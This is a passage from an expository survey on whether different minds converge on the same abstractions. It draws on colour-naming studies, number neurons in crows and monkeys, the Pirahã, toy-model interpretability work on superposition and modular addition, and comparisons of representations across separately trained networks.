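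A limited budget determines roughly how much detail a colour vocabulary has, but there are many good places to put the boundaries. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because two species with identical eyes and budgets could end up with efficient vocabularies whose categories only partly overlap. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) argues that a language's existing colour words affect which efficient vocabulary it moves to next.

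Another difficulty is that speakers of the same language often have different colour vocabularies, as *The color communication game* points out. Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged each language's speakers into one representative speaker. Their model correctly predicts fuzzy boundaries, but averaging people who have sharp boundaries in different places would also produce fuzzy ones.

Carlsson and colleagues looked for a process that would favour the human vocabularies among all the efficient ones. They trained pairs of small neural networks, a speaker and a listener, and rewarded them when the listener's guess was close to the speaker's colour. Each new pair first learned from examples produced by the previous pair. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and tended to be closer to human ones than the random vocabularies were. Even when the networks had 100 words available, their vocabularies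 stayed within the human range of complexity. Learning or communication alone worked less well.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) concluded that efficient colour naming comes from having to communicate in separate words and doesn't depend on human biology. But Carlsson and colleagues note that the categories in that experiment differed somewhat from human ones. Their own networks still relied on human perception, because they received colours as CIELAB coordinates and earned rewards for guesses that humans would consider close. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while people have three, and these experiments don't show what categories a similar network would form with a bird's sense of similarity.

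### Monkeys with human colour vision

Macaques see colour almost exactly as people do but have no words for it. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether macaques form the same colour categories as people. A monkey saw a coloured disc, waited less than a second, and then chose among four discs, one of which matched exactly. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 hues. If a monkey has a category centred on a particular green, its mistakes should be biased towards that green.

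The monkeys' mistakes seemed to lean towards two colours, peach and teal, which could reflect either shared colour categories or hues that weren't evenly spaced for the eye. A category makes a monkey mistake an outlying colour for a central one more often than the reverse, while uneven spacing makes both mistakes equally likely. The monkeys' shared pattern fitted uneven spacing, so Garside and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had no colour categories in common. One monkey did have a category of its own for pea green, which suggests the method could have detected shared categories. The same analysis found evidence of shared categories in data from English speakers.

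Similar eyes therefore aren't enough to produce similar colour categories. Garside and colleagues think language probably explains the difference, though they admit that human and monkey brains differ in other ways too. Four monkeys is also a small sample, and other species may differ. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes older experiments in which pigeons, chicks and goldfish seemed to have stable colour boundaries. In the pigeon experiment, the birds switched from one match to another at nearly the same hues even after training on different colours. Researchers would need to rule out uneven spacing there as well before they could be sure these are categories.

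### Colour categories in language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, used language models to repeat two experiments first done with people. In the first, they asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English, giving the colours either as image patches or as the red, green and blue values that computer screens use. Larger models, and those with extra training in following instructions, generally named the colours more like English speakers. But many models did poorly, including one with 70 billion weights. A few produced categories more like those of small languages in the World Color Survey.

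The second experiment tested how the models use words they have never seen. In the human version, which Jing Xu and colleagues published in 2013, people learned made-up words for randomly grouped colours and then labelled all 330 chips. A sample of their answers became the lesson for the next person. Over 13 such generations, the random groups turned into categories like those of real languages. Imel and Zaslavsky ran the same kind of chain with four large models, telling them only that the items had certain "features", not that they were colours.

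After about four generations, all four models' vocabularies were close to the efficiency limit. Only Google's Gemini 2.0 covered the full range of complexity seen in human languages, while the other three settled on a few broad categories. Imel and Zaslavsky think this may be because the models had to combine dozens of examples at once (84 in the 14-word version). If they are right, a tighter limit on how much a model can take in gives it a coarser vocabulary that is still efficient, which is close to what rate-distortion theory predicts.

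This is weaker evidence that non-human minds would invent human colour categories. The models were trained on a vast amount of human text, and web pages often list screen colour values next to colour names, so a model could have recognised the "features" as colours. Two other results make this more plausible. In the English task, even the best models did poorly when the colours were given as CIELAB coordinates, which are much rarer online. Gemini also had trouble grouping circles that varied in size and spoke angle when it received each circle as a pair of numbers, but its chains produced compact categories when it received pictures of the circles.

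### Number neurons in crows and monkeys

Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can all tell larger groups of things from smaller ones. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* cites work on all six. The most detailed evidence about how brains do this comes from monkeys and crows, much of it from neurobiologist Andreas Nieder's laboratory.

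In the usual task, the animal sees a display of dots, remembers the number through a short delay, and then picks out another display with the same number. The experimenters vary the dots' size and arrangement so that the animal can't match the pictures instead. Meanwhile, electrodes record the activity of individual neurons. In monkeys, some neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex each respond most strongly to one particular number. A neuron that responds most strongly to four responds a little less to three or five, and less still to two or six.

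Crows have neurons that behave in much the same way, although their brains have no six-layered cortex like a monkey's. The neurons are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which seems to do a similar job to the prefrontal cortex but has a completely different architecture after 320 million years of separate evolution. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* (Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder, 2018) reports hardly any number neurons in the hippocampus of two crows recorded during the dot task, though the team had earlier found plenty in the nidopallium of the same birds.

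Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow*, trained crows to look at a display and then peck the matching number of times. Some neurons signalled the number of pecks before the crow began, and their combined activity predicted whether it would peck too few or too many times. The crows could apply the same number to dots and to their own actions, which is a good reason to call the number an abstraction.

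The number findings in crows and monkeys are better evidence of convergence than anything about colour, because the brain areas involved evolved separately and are laid out very differently. But the ability to compare numbers may be much older than those brain areas. If fish and amphibians have it, the common ancestor of crows and monkeys could have had it too, and both lines may have inherited the ability and then evolved new brain areas to support it. Crows and monkeys also both compute with nerve cells. Erik and colleagues quote a summary by Jan Kirchner of a similar pattern in vision, where flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, though the arrangement of those neurons differs a lot between species. Similar neurons in distant species could reflect the structure of the world, or what nerve cells do easily.

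### Why large numbers blur

Animals and people who don't count can distinguish 5 things from 10 about as well as 50 from 100, but they find 50 and 55 hard to tell apart. Their uncertainty about a number grows in proportion to its size. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* explains that number neurons in monkeys and birds fit this pattern. Their response curves are best described on a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios are equal distances, so 5 is as far from 10 as 50 is from 100.

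If the brain stores the logarithm of a number with the same amount of random error whatever the number's size, its ability to distinguish *m* from *n* depends on log *m* − log *n*. This equals log(*m*/*n*), so only the ratio matters. If the typical error is 15%, the brain's estimate of 10 is off by about 1.5 and its estimate of 100 by about 15.

Limited capacity may explain why brains blur numbers this way. If an animal had only ten number categories to cover everything from 1 to 1,023 and made them equally wide, the first would run from 1 to about 102, and the animal couldn't tell one predator from fifty. If each category were instead twice as wide as the one before, the first four would be 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, and the last would be 512–1,023. The animal would then never be wrong by more than a factor of about two. This arrangement makes sense if small groups are common and the difference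 between 2 and 4 matters more than the difference between 502 and 504.

People recognise the size of groups smaller than about four almost instantly and with high accuracy. *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude* notes that researchers disagree about whether a separate system handles these small groups. A mind with more computational capacity should estimate number more precisely, until it can tell every whole number apart. Finer distinctions would be no use, because no group has between four and five members, whereas colour varies continuously.

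### People without number words

Erik and colleagues point out that agreement between humans is only weak evidence about all possible minds. But differences between humans can refute a claim about all minds. For example, if some people have no exact numbers, then not every intelligent creature develops them automatically.

The Pirahã, a small group in the Brazilian Amazon, are the best-known case. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* notes that researchers have described their language as having words only for "one", "two" and "many", or as having no number words at all. In 2004, the psychologist Peter Gordon asked Pirahã speakers to lay out the same number of objects as in a group he had arranged. They did well with up to two or three objects. With larger groups they were only roughly right, and their errors grew with group size, as we would expect if they were estimating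 the number.

Michael Frank and colleagues repeated some of Gordon's tasks in 2008. They also found that Pirahã speakers used the supposed word for "one" for larger quantities, up to about six, when the researchers counted down from ten. Participants could exactly match the number of objects in a row, even a long one, if the row stayed in view. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the row first, or dropped the objects one by one into a container. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, this means that the participants could use numerical concepts without number words, but that the words would have helped them remember larger sets.

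Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed these results after retesting Pirahã speakers in 2012. The speakers they tested made errors with more than three objects even when the row was in view. They suggested that people in the village Frank's team had visited might have been taught some numbers. It is therefore uncertain how well people without any number words can match large groups, though all three studies found that they remembered exact quantities poorly.

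Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* also describes children in northern Australia whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, lack words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on tasks with exact numbers, mainly by using the positions of objects. But the Tsimane' of Bolivia could match groups of objects exactly only about as far as they could count. Reports that a language lacks higher numbers can also be wrong. Researchers had claimed that Awetý, a language of Brazil, had numbers only up to five or ten, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) showed that it has a system of twenty number expressions.

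### Is arithmetic inevitable?

Minsky expected any mind that explores simple ideas to come across ordinary arithmetic, and Kulveit expects all aliens in our universe to discover it. The Pirahã are evidence that a human brain and a world full of countable things aren't enough to produce arithmetic. According to *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic*, a community also needs a language expressive enough for arithmetic. Animals have had an approximate number sense for millions of years, but it doesn't turn into arithmetic by itself.

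But nobody in these studies uses an arithmetic that conflicts with ours. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that most Pano languages, spoken in Amazonia, have no settled number words beyond "one" and "two". As trade and contact with outsiders have increased, speakers have borrowed Spanish numbers or invented new expressions. They readily recognised that Spanish numbers are useful, and the natural abstraction hypothesis requires little more than that. Minsky's sparseness principle is about what a mind will find if it looks for a way to count, so a community that never looks for one isn't a counterexample.

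Approximate number is the closest alternative to exact number, but it is only a less precise version of it. Someone who has only approximate number can see that 50 sheep are more than 30, but not that one of the 50 is missing. They could find out by keeping one pebble for each sheep and matching pebbles to sheep every evening. A number word does the same job as the pebbles and takes up far less room in memory. A mind that could easily remember every sheep would notice the missing one without counting or pebbles, so it would have less need for numbers, at least for this purpose.

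These people and animals also all live on Earth, among solid objects that stay separate. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish alone in the depths of the Pacific, aware only of motion, temperature and pressure. He suggested that it would have no reason to invent whole numbers, because it would have nothing around it to count. Minsky could reply that the jellyfish might count its own pulses, but no experiment with crows, monkeys or people can show whether it would.

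## Experiments that change a network's size or design

An experimenter can change a neural network's size or design while keeping its training data and goal the same, which nobody can do with a crow or a person. If the data also follow a rule the experimenter chose, the experimenter knows which abstractions to look for inside the network. These experiments are limited because the tasks are tiny and a human picked the rule.

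### Fewer dimensions than features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied what a small network does when it has more useful features to represent than it has room for. Their networks compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers (the network's internal dimensions) and are trained to rebuild the original list. Each feature is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. A feature's sparsity is the chance that it is zero, and its importance is how heavily errors in rebuilding it count in the network's score.

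When all five features were always present, networks with two dimensions stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks stored four and dropped the least important. At 90%, they stored all five.

The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose a network has a single number, *h*, for two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It could use *h* for *x*₁ alone and always guess the average for *x*₂. Or it could set *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and treat a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, then *h* is 0.8 and the network gets both right. If *x*₂ is 0.3, *h* falls to 0.5, and the network rebuilds the pair as 0.5 and 0. Sharing only causes errors when both features are present at once. For two equally important features, the average squared errors are:

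| Chance that each feature is present | Error if the network drops one | Error if the two share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of sharing superposition. It depends on a step that turns negative numbers into zero, which removes some of the interference between features. Without that step, storing more features than the network has dimensions never helps.

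Differences in importance matter most when features are common. If two features are each present half the time, sharing a dimension is worthwhile only when the less important one is at least two-thirds as important as the other. Otherwise the network does better to represent only the more important one. If each is present 10% of the time, sharing is worthwhile once the less important one has about 6% of the other's importance. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of feature importance and sparsity, and found that the networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own.

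In a larger version of the experiment with 400 equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the networks learned. So a smaller network either has a subset of a larger network's features or has the same features with more interference. Both outcomes fit the claim that minds draw their concepts from a common set. Superposition can also make a network's concepts look stranger than they are. For example, a single unit might respond to both dogs and invoices because two ordinary features share it.

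These experiments can't show whether a small network would invent categories of its own, because the researchers supplied the features and scored the networks on rebuilding them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to measure superposition in networks whose true features nobody knows. It uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list.

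### Which skills a larger network adds

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in discrete pieces, called quanta, and learn the most frequently used ones first. If so, a larger network would know everything a smaller one knows, plus some rarer things.

Their proposal also explains why networks improve smoothly and predictably as they grow. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with probability proportional to *k*^−(α+1). A network that has learned the *n* most common skills has an avoidable error proportional to *n*^−α. The network learns each skill suddenly, but its average improvement over thousands of skills looks smooth.

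They tested this on 500 puzzles of the parity type described earlier, in which a light depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are up. Each puzzle used three of the same 100 switches, and an extra signal identified the puzzle. The most common puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The networks had between 10 and 500 units in their single hidden layer. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency, and each puzzle had a rough minimum size at which networks began to solve it. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting weights also influence which puzzles it learns.

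The puzzles were unrelated, so no network could have replaced several of them with one general idea, but real data may allow that. In Finzi and colleagues' cellular automaton experiment, networks with more computing power apparently ran the rule instead of relying on a long list of patterns. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a larger scale might completely change what networks learn, not just add to it.

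Their evidence from language models is weaker. In models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, predictions of some words improved suddenly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. This could mean that each word depends on many skills or that learning is gradual. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same skill. If the theory is right, cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

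Later work has mostly questioned whether frequency alone sets the order in which networks learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast networks improve with training time. It proposes a "domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. This model seems to fit published results better. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta model treats skills as independent, and that the clusters often don't match skills a person would recognise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn the parts of a task before the whole, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

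If skills build on one another, a larger network should have most of the skills of a smaller one trained on the same data. Data can also limit how many skills a network learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta model to networks that train repeatedly on the same text. Repetition doesn't provide examples of new rare skills, so a larger network benefits only if it also has enough distinct text. A mind with a large memory but little variety in its experience might therefore have no more concepts than one with a smaller memory.

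### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned modular addition from examples. It had discovered a solution based on trigonometry. With 59 numbers instead of 12, the solution has three steps:

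1. Place each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/59, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and store the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Add the angles for *a* and *b*, using formulas such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With *k* = 17, numbers that are 7 apart sit next to each other on the circle, so an answer that is off by 7 scores 0.994 instead of 1. With *k* = 3, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 20, and with *k* = 44 they are off by 4. When a network adds the scores from all three circles, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets at most 1.94.

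In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other designs would find the same solution. Adding angles requires multiplication, which a transformer can do through attention, a mechanism that computes from the input how much weight to give each part of it. They trained a normal transformer and one with attention fixed at a constant. The normal one used the trigonometric solution, which they call the clock.

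The network with fixed attention appeared to use a different method, called the pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 1 and 5 and between 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3, while the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in.

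The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the clock network got them all right.

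"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied the strength of attention continuously from none to full, and the width of the networks from 32 to 512. Networks switched quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as attention got stronger, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy, so nobody could tell from their answers which method they used.

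Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These figures may overstate the variety, because the test requires each of the main directions in a network's activity to contain a single frequency, and a network that blended several circles would fail it. Mixing several frequencies produces looping curves like the ones they found.

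In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question to other operations with a similar structure, called groups. Their main example was combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians can describe any such system with a short list of basic building blocks. The circles of different frequencies are a special case of these blocks. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks always used these building blocks, but that different networks used different ones. Erik and colleagues note that the number of blocks and the order in which the networks learned them also varied, even with the same design and the same order of data.

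Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all similarly trained networks learn the same features, from weak universality, in which the networks follow the same principles but the details vary somewhat arbitrarily. They found evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the shared principle is in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same kind of network and found almost no sign of the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described. Instead, units responded to cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related rearrangements. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by which object ends up first gives five sets of 24. A network that uses cosets produces many of the same statistical patterns as one that multiplies matrices, so researchers could mistake one for the other.

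### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences between the clock and the pizza are mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) likens all the networks' solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

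This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but the networks do something similar with fuzzy sets. With *k* = 17, a unit that responds most strongly to 10 responds nearly as strongly to 3 and 17, and a bit less to 55 and 24, because adding or subtracting 7 moves a number only slightly around the circle. Units with other frequencies respond to other fuzzy sets, and the right answer is the only number near the middle of all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted both types of transformer, and simpler networks without attention, across many training settings. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact sets.

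McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer to a sum modulo 59 scores higher than every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough for a modulus of 5,900. In practice, the number of frequencies grew in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, as the theorem suggests. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers, which used every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding another layer or learned positions reduced this to a handful, but they don't know why.

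Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the shapes that the numbers form inside hundreds of trained networks. The clock and pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, represented pairs of numbers as points on the same flat disc in the first layer after attention. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Of the four designs, only the one that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, was clearly different. It learned a doughnut shape that needs four dimensions.

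Whether these count as the same abstraction depends on the level of description. All the networks give the same answers, and no two have the same weights, so only the levels in between are interesting. One way to compare them is to ask which of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers a network can still tell apart at this stage. On a single circle:

- The clock formula keeps only the sum, so it sorts the pairs into 59 groups.
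- The disc keeps both numbers but not their order, which makes 1,770 groups.
- The doughnut keeps the order as well, so every pair has its own group.

Each scheme subdivides the groups in the one before it. The designs differ in how early they discard information. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly show that the disc is a flattened doughnut.

The frequencies, however, depend on a network's random starting weights. A network with *k* = 17 treats 10 as similar to 3 and 17, while a network with *k* = 3 treats it as similar to 30 and 49. If both networks were noisy, they would make different mistakes, so their fuzzy categories do cut across each other. Neither frequency is better, because 59 is prime and the circles differ only in how they label the numbers. In this way they resemble the artificial colour vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any human language. Translating between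 circles is easy, though, because someone who understood one would need to learn only the value of *k* to understand another.

If a description is so general that every solution fits it, finding that networks share it means nothing. The description McCracken and colleagues give excludes a table of all 3,481 answers, which networks often come close to building early in training, when they memorise the examples. It also excludes the method most people would use, which is to add the numbers normally and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more. The small networks' solutions seem to resemble one another but not ours. One likely reason is that the networks receive the numbers as arbitrary symbols and never do any other arithmetic.

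*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model first does ordinary addition in base 10, then converts the result to a month. It uses the same mechanism, involving 28 units, for days of the week and hours. Like the small networks, it represents numbers with waves of several frequencies, but it reuses one general method of addition. This is closer to what a person does, although the model must have picked up base 10, a human convention, from human text. The study covers only one model.

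### Do networks discover the laws of physics?

Physics gives a harder test, because a network could predict motion well without physicists' concepts. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a network may see thousands of examples and never learn that a ball thrown upwards comes back at about the same speed. The paper builds some physics into the design by having the network learn a Lagrangian, a single formula (usually the energy of motion minus the stored energy) from which the equations of motion follow. This network conserved energy better than an ordinary one.

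In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) asked whether separate neural networks would arrive at the same theory. They trained many networks from different random starting points on standard mechanics problems. Each network could learn either a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian, which is usually the total energy written in terms of position and momentum. As the researchers added more physical systems to the training data, the networks' theories became more alike, though they sometimes split into groups with different theories. Networks tended towards Hamiltonian theories for simple systems and Lagrangian theories for more complicated ones.

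It makes sense that more systems would bring the theories together, because each additional system rules out some theories that worked for the earlier ones. A network trained only on a weight on a spring could multiply its Lagrangian by any constant and still predict the same motion. Physicists can also translate between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, so even the networks that disagreed may have had compatible concepts. But the researchers built both options into the design, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network would come up with either on its own.

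Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network without such help. They trained it to predict the paths of planets, which it learned to do very well. They asked whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. To find out, they gave it a small amount of data about forces and examined how it generalized to new cases. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need only a few examples.

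The model didn't extrapolate from the data according to Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

This result is a problem for anyone who expects Newton's law to appear in every good predictor of orbits, but less of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A planet that circles a single star follows an ellipse, and someone who knows the ellipse and the planet's present position can predict its path without thinking about forces. Johannes Kepler did this decades before Newton. Newton's law becomes much more useful to someone who also wants to predict falling apples, tides and comets, and the model had no such tasks. Wentworth's condition that minds must be fairly general-purpose would exclude this model, just as it excludes the programs in the pixel game. But models that did better on the extrapolation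 test of Vafa and colleagues also did better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws, so a more versatile learner is under some pressure to find those laws.

### Quantum-like states in ordinary networks

As discussed earlier, classical and quantum observers disagreed about which of two magnetic chains took less memory to predict. Riechers, Shai and colleagues studied which kind of description real networks use in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). They trained networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from known random processes, then compared the networks' internal activity with the summary of the past that an ideal predictor would keep.

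For some processes, a classical model with a finite number of states can't keep this summary up to date. In a made-up example, a dial turns by exactly one radian at each step, and its angle sets the chance that the next symbol is a 1. A full turn is 2π radians, which is an irrational number, so the dial never points in exactly the same direction twice. A model with a finite number of states can only approximate the angle. But two ordinary numbers, the angle's cosine and sine, track it exactly, and updating them takes only multiplication by fixed weights and addition.

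Quantum states are similarly compact. The simplest quantum system has infinitely many possible states, but three numbers are enough to describe any of them. The researchers used processes that have a compact quantum description, and others, which they call post-quantum, whose compact description follows neither classical nor quantum rules. The networks' internal activity matched these compact descriptions, with far fewer dimensions than a classical model would seem to need. The researchers did not give the networks any description of the process that generated the data.

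The networks ran on ordinary computer chips, so "quantum" refers only to the mathematics. A network's internal activity consists of continuous numbers, and the operation that takes the least computation is multiplying them by weights and adding the results. Quantum descriptions suit such a system very well. Riechers and colleagues found much the same geometry in transformers and in two older designs that read one symbol at a time. The designs did converge, but all three use continuous numbers and the same general training method.

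As with the magnetic chains, any ideal predictor would draw the same distinctions between pasts, whatever its hardware. But a mind with only a small number of distinct memory states would have to merge pasts that the networks distinguish. It would divide the dial's circle into arcs, and as with the evenly spaced numbers, the arcs of minds with different amounts of memory could partly overlap, with neither arc contained in the other.

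## Comparisons between separately trained networks

Researchers can't check a network trained on millions of photographs or web pages against a known rule, as they could with modular addition, because nobody knows beforehand which abstractions it should learn. But they can measure how similar two separately trained networks are. Matching the networks unit by unit is difficult because they may have different numbers of units and may spread the same feature over many of them. Researchers therefore usually test whether inputs that produce similar activity in one network also produce similar activity in the other.

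### Neighbours and distances

Suppose an image network receives photographs of five things and a text network receives a caption for each. Real networks turn each input into hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose these two produce only one number per input, so each network places the five things along a line.

| Item | Position in image network | Nearest neighbour | Position in text network | Nearest neighbour |
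|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 4 | Dog |
| Dog | 2 | Wolf | 3 | Cat |
| Wolf | 3 | Dog | 0 | Dog |
| Car | 10 | Bus | 21 | Bus |
| Bus | 11 | Car | 20 | Car |

Every item except the dog has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so their neighbour overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. Unrelated networks would average 1/4, since each item has four possible neighbours. With more items, researchers list each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. For *n* items, the average overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1).

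Other measures compare the overall geometry. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' full tables of similarities between items and gives a score from 0 to 1. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two columns of positions, and in this example it is 0.87. If the text network put the wolf at −100, the wolf's nearest neighbour would still be the dog and the overlap would stay at 0.8, but CKA would drop to 0.16.

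*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether networks converge until we specify which differences to ignore. If two representations count as the same whenever a linear map converts one into the other, almost any two networks will match once they have at least as many dimensions as there are test items. If every distance between items has to match exactly, networks of different designs will almost never count as the same.

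### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their goals, data and types of input differ. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the data the networks receive, such as photographs and captions.

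Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks with various designs, goals and training data. Networks that did well on a broad set of visual tasks tended to have similar neighbours, while weaker ones varied more. They then compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image networks. But even the best-matched networks shared an average of only 1.6 of each picture's ten neighbours (a score of 0.16), compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

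"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes three reasons why separately trained networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for a network trained on many tasks than for one trained on a single task. A larger network is more likely to be able to contain the best representation, so two large networks may both learn it, while two small ones would learn different approximations. Training also seems to favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

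The capacity hypothesis, which concerns network size, predicts that minds grow more alike as their limits loosen, whereas Minsky expected tight limits to make them alike. The two views are partly compatible, because a built-in preference for simple solutions could constrain a large network much as tight limits would. Without such a preference, a larger network could also contain many more odd solutions. The capacity hypothesis also assumes that there is a single best representation. In the experiments on modular addition, circles with different frequencies worked equally well, so making the network larger would not favor any one of them.

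Huh and colleagues back up their hypothesis with a derivation for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and cameras and writers each record every event without losing anything. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best such network gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

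plus a constant. This is how much more often they occur together than they would by coincidence. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50. Describing the events in words instead of pictures changes their names but not how often they coincide, so the image network and the text network end up with the same similarities.

Real photographs and sentences do lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and they found that more detailed captions raised the overlap. The derivation also depends on how often things occur together in the training data, so aliens with the same kind of network on a different planet would get different similarities.

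### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks could get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width, because the CKA similarity score of two unrelated networks is above zero and rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test items. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

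Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong text, and repeats the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

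Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks on the original Wikipedia pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap, which chance affects far less, stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout.

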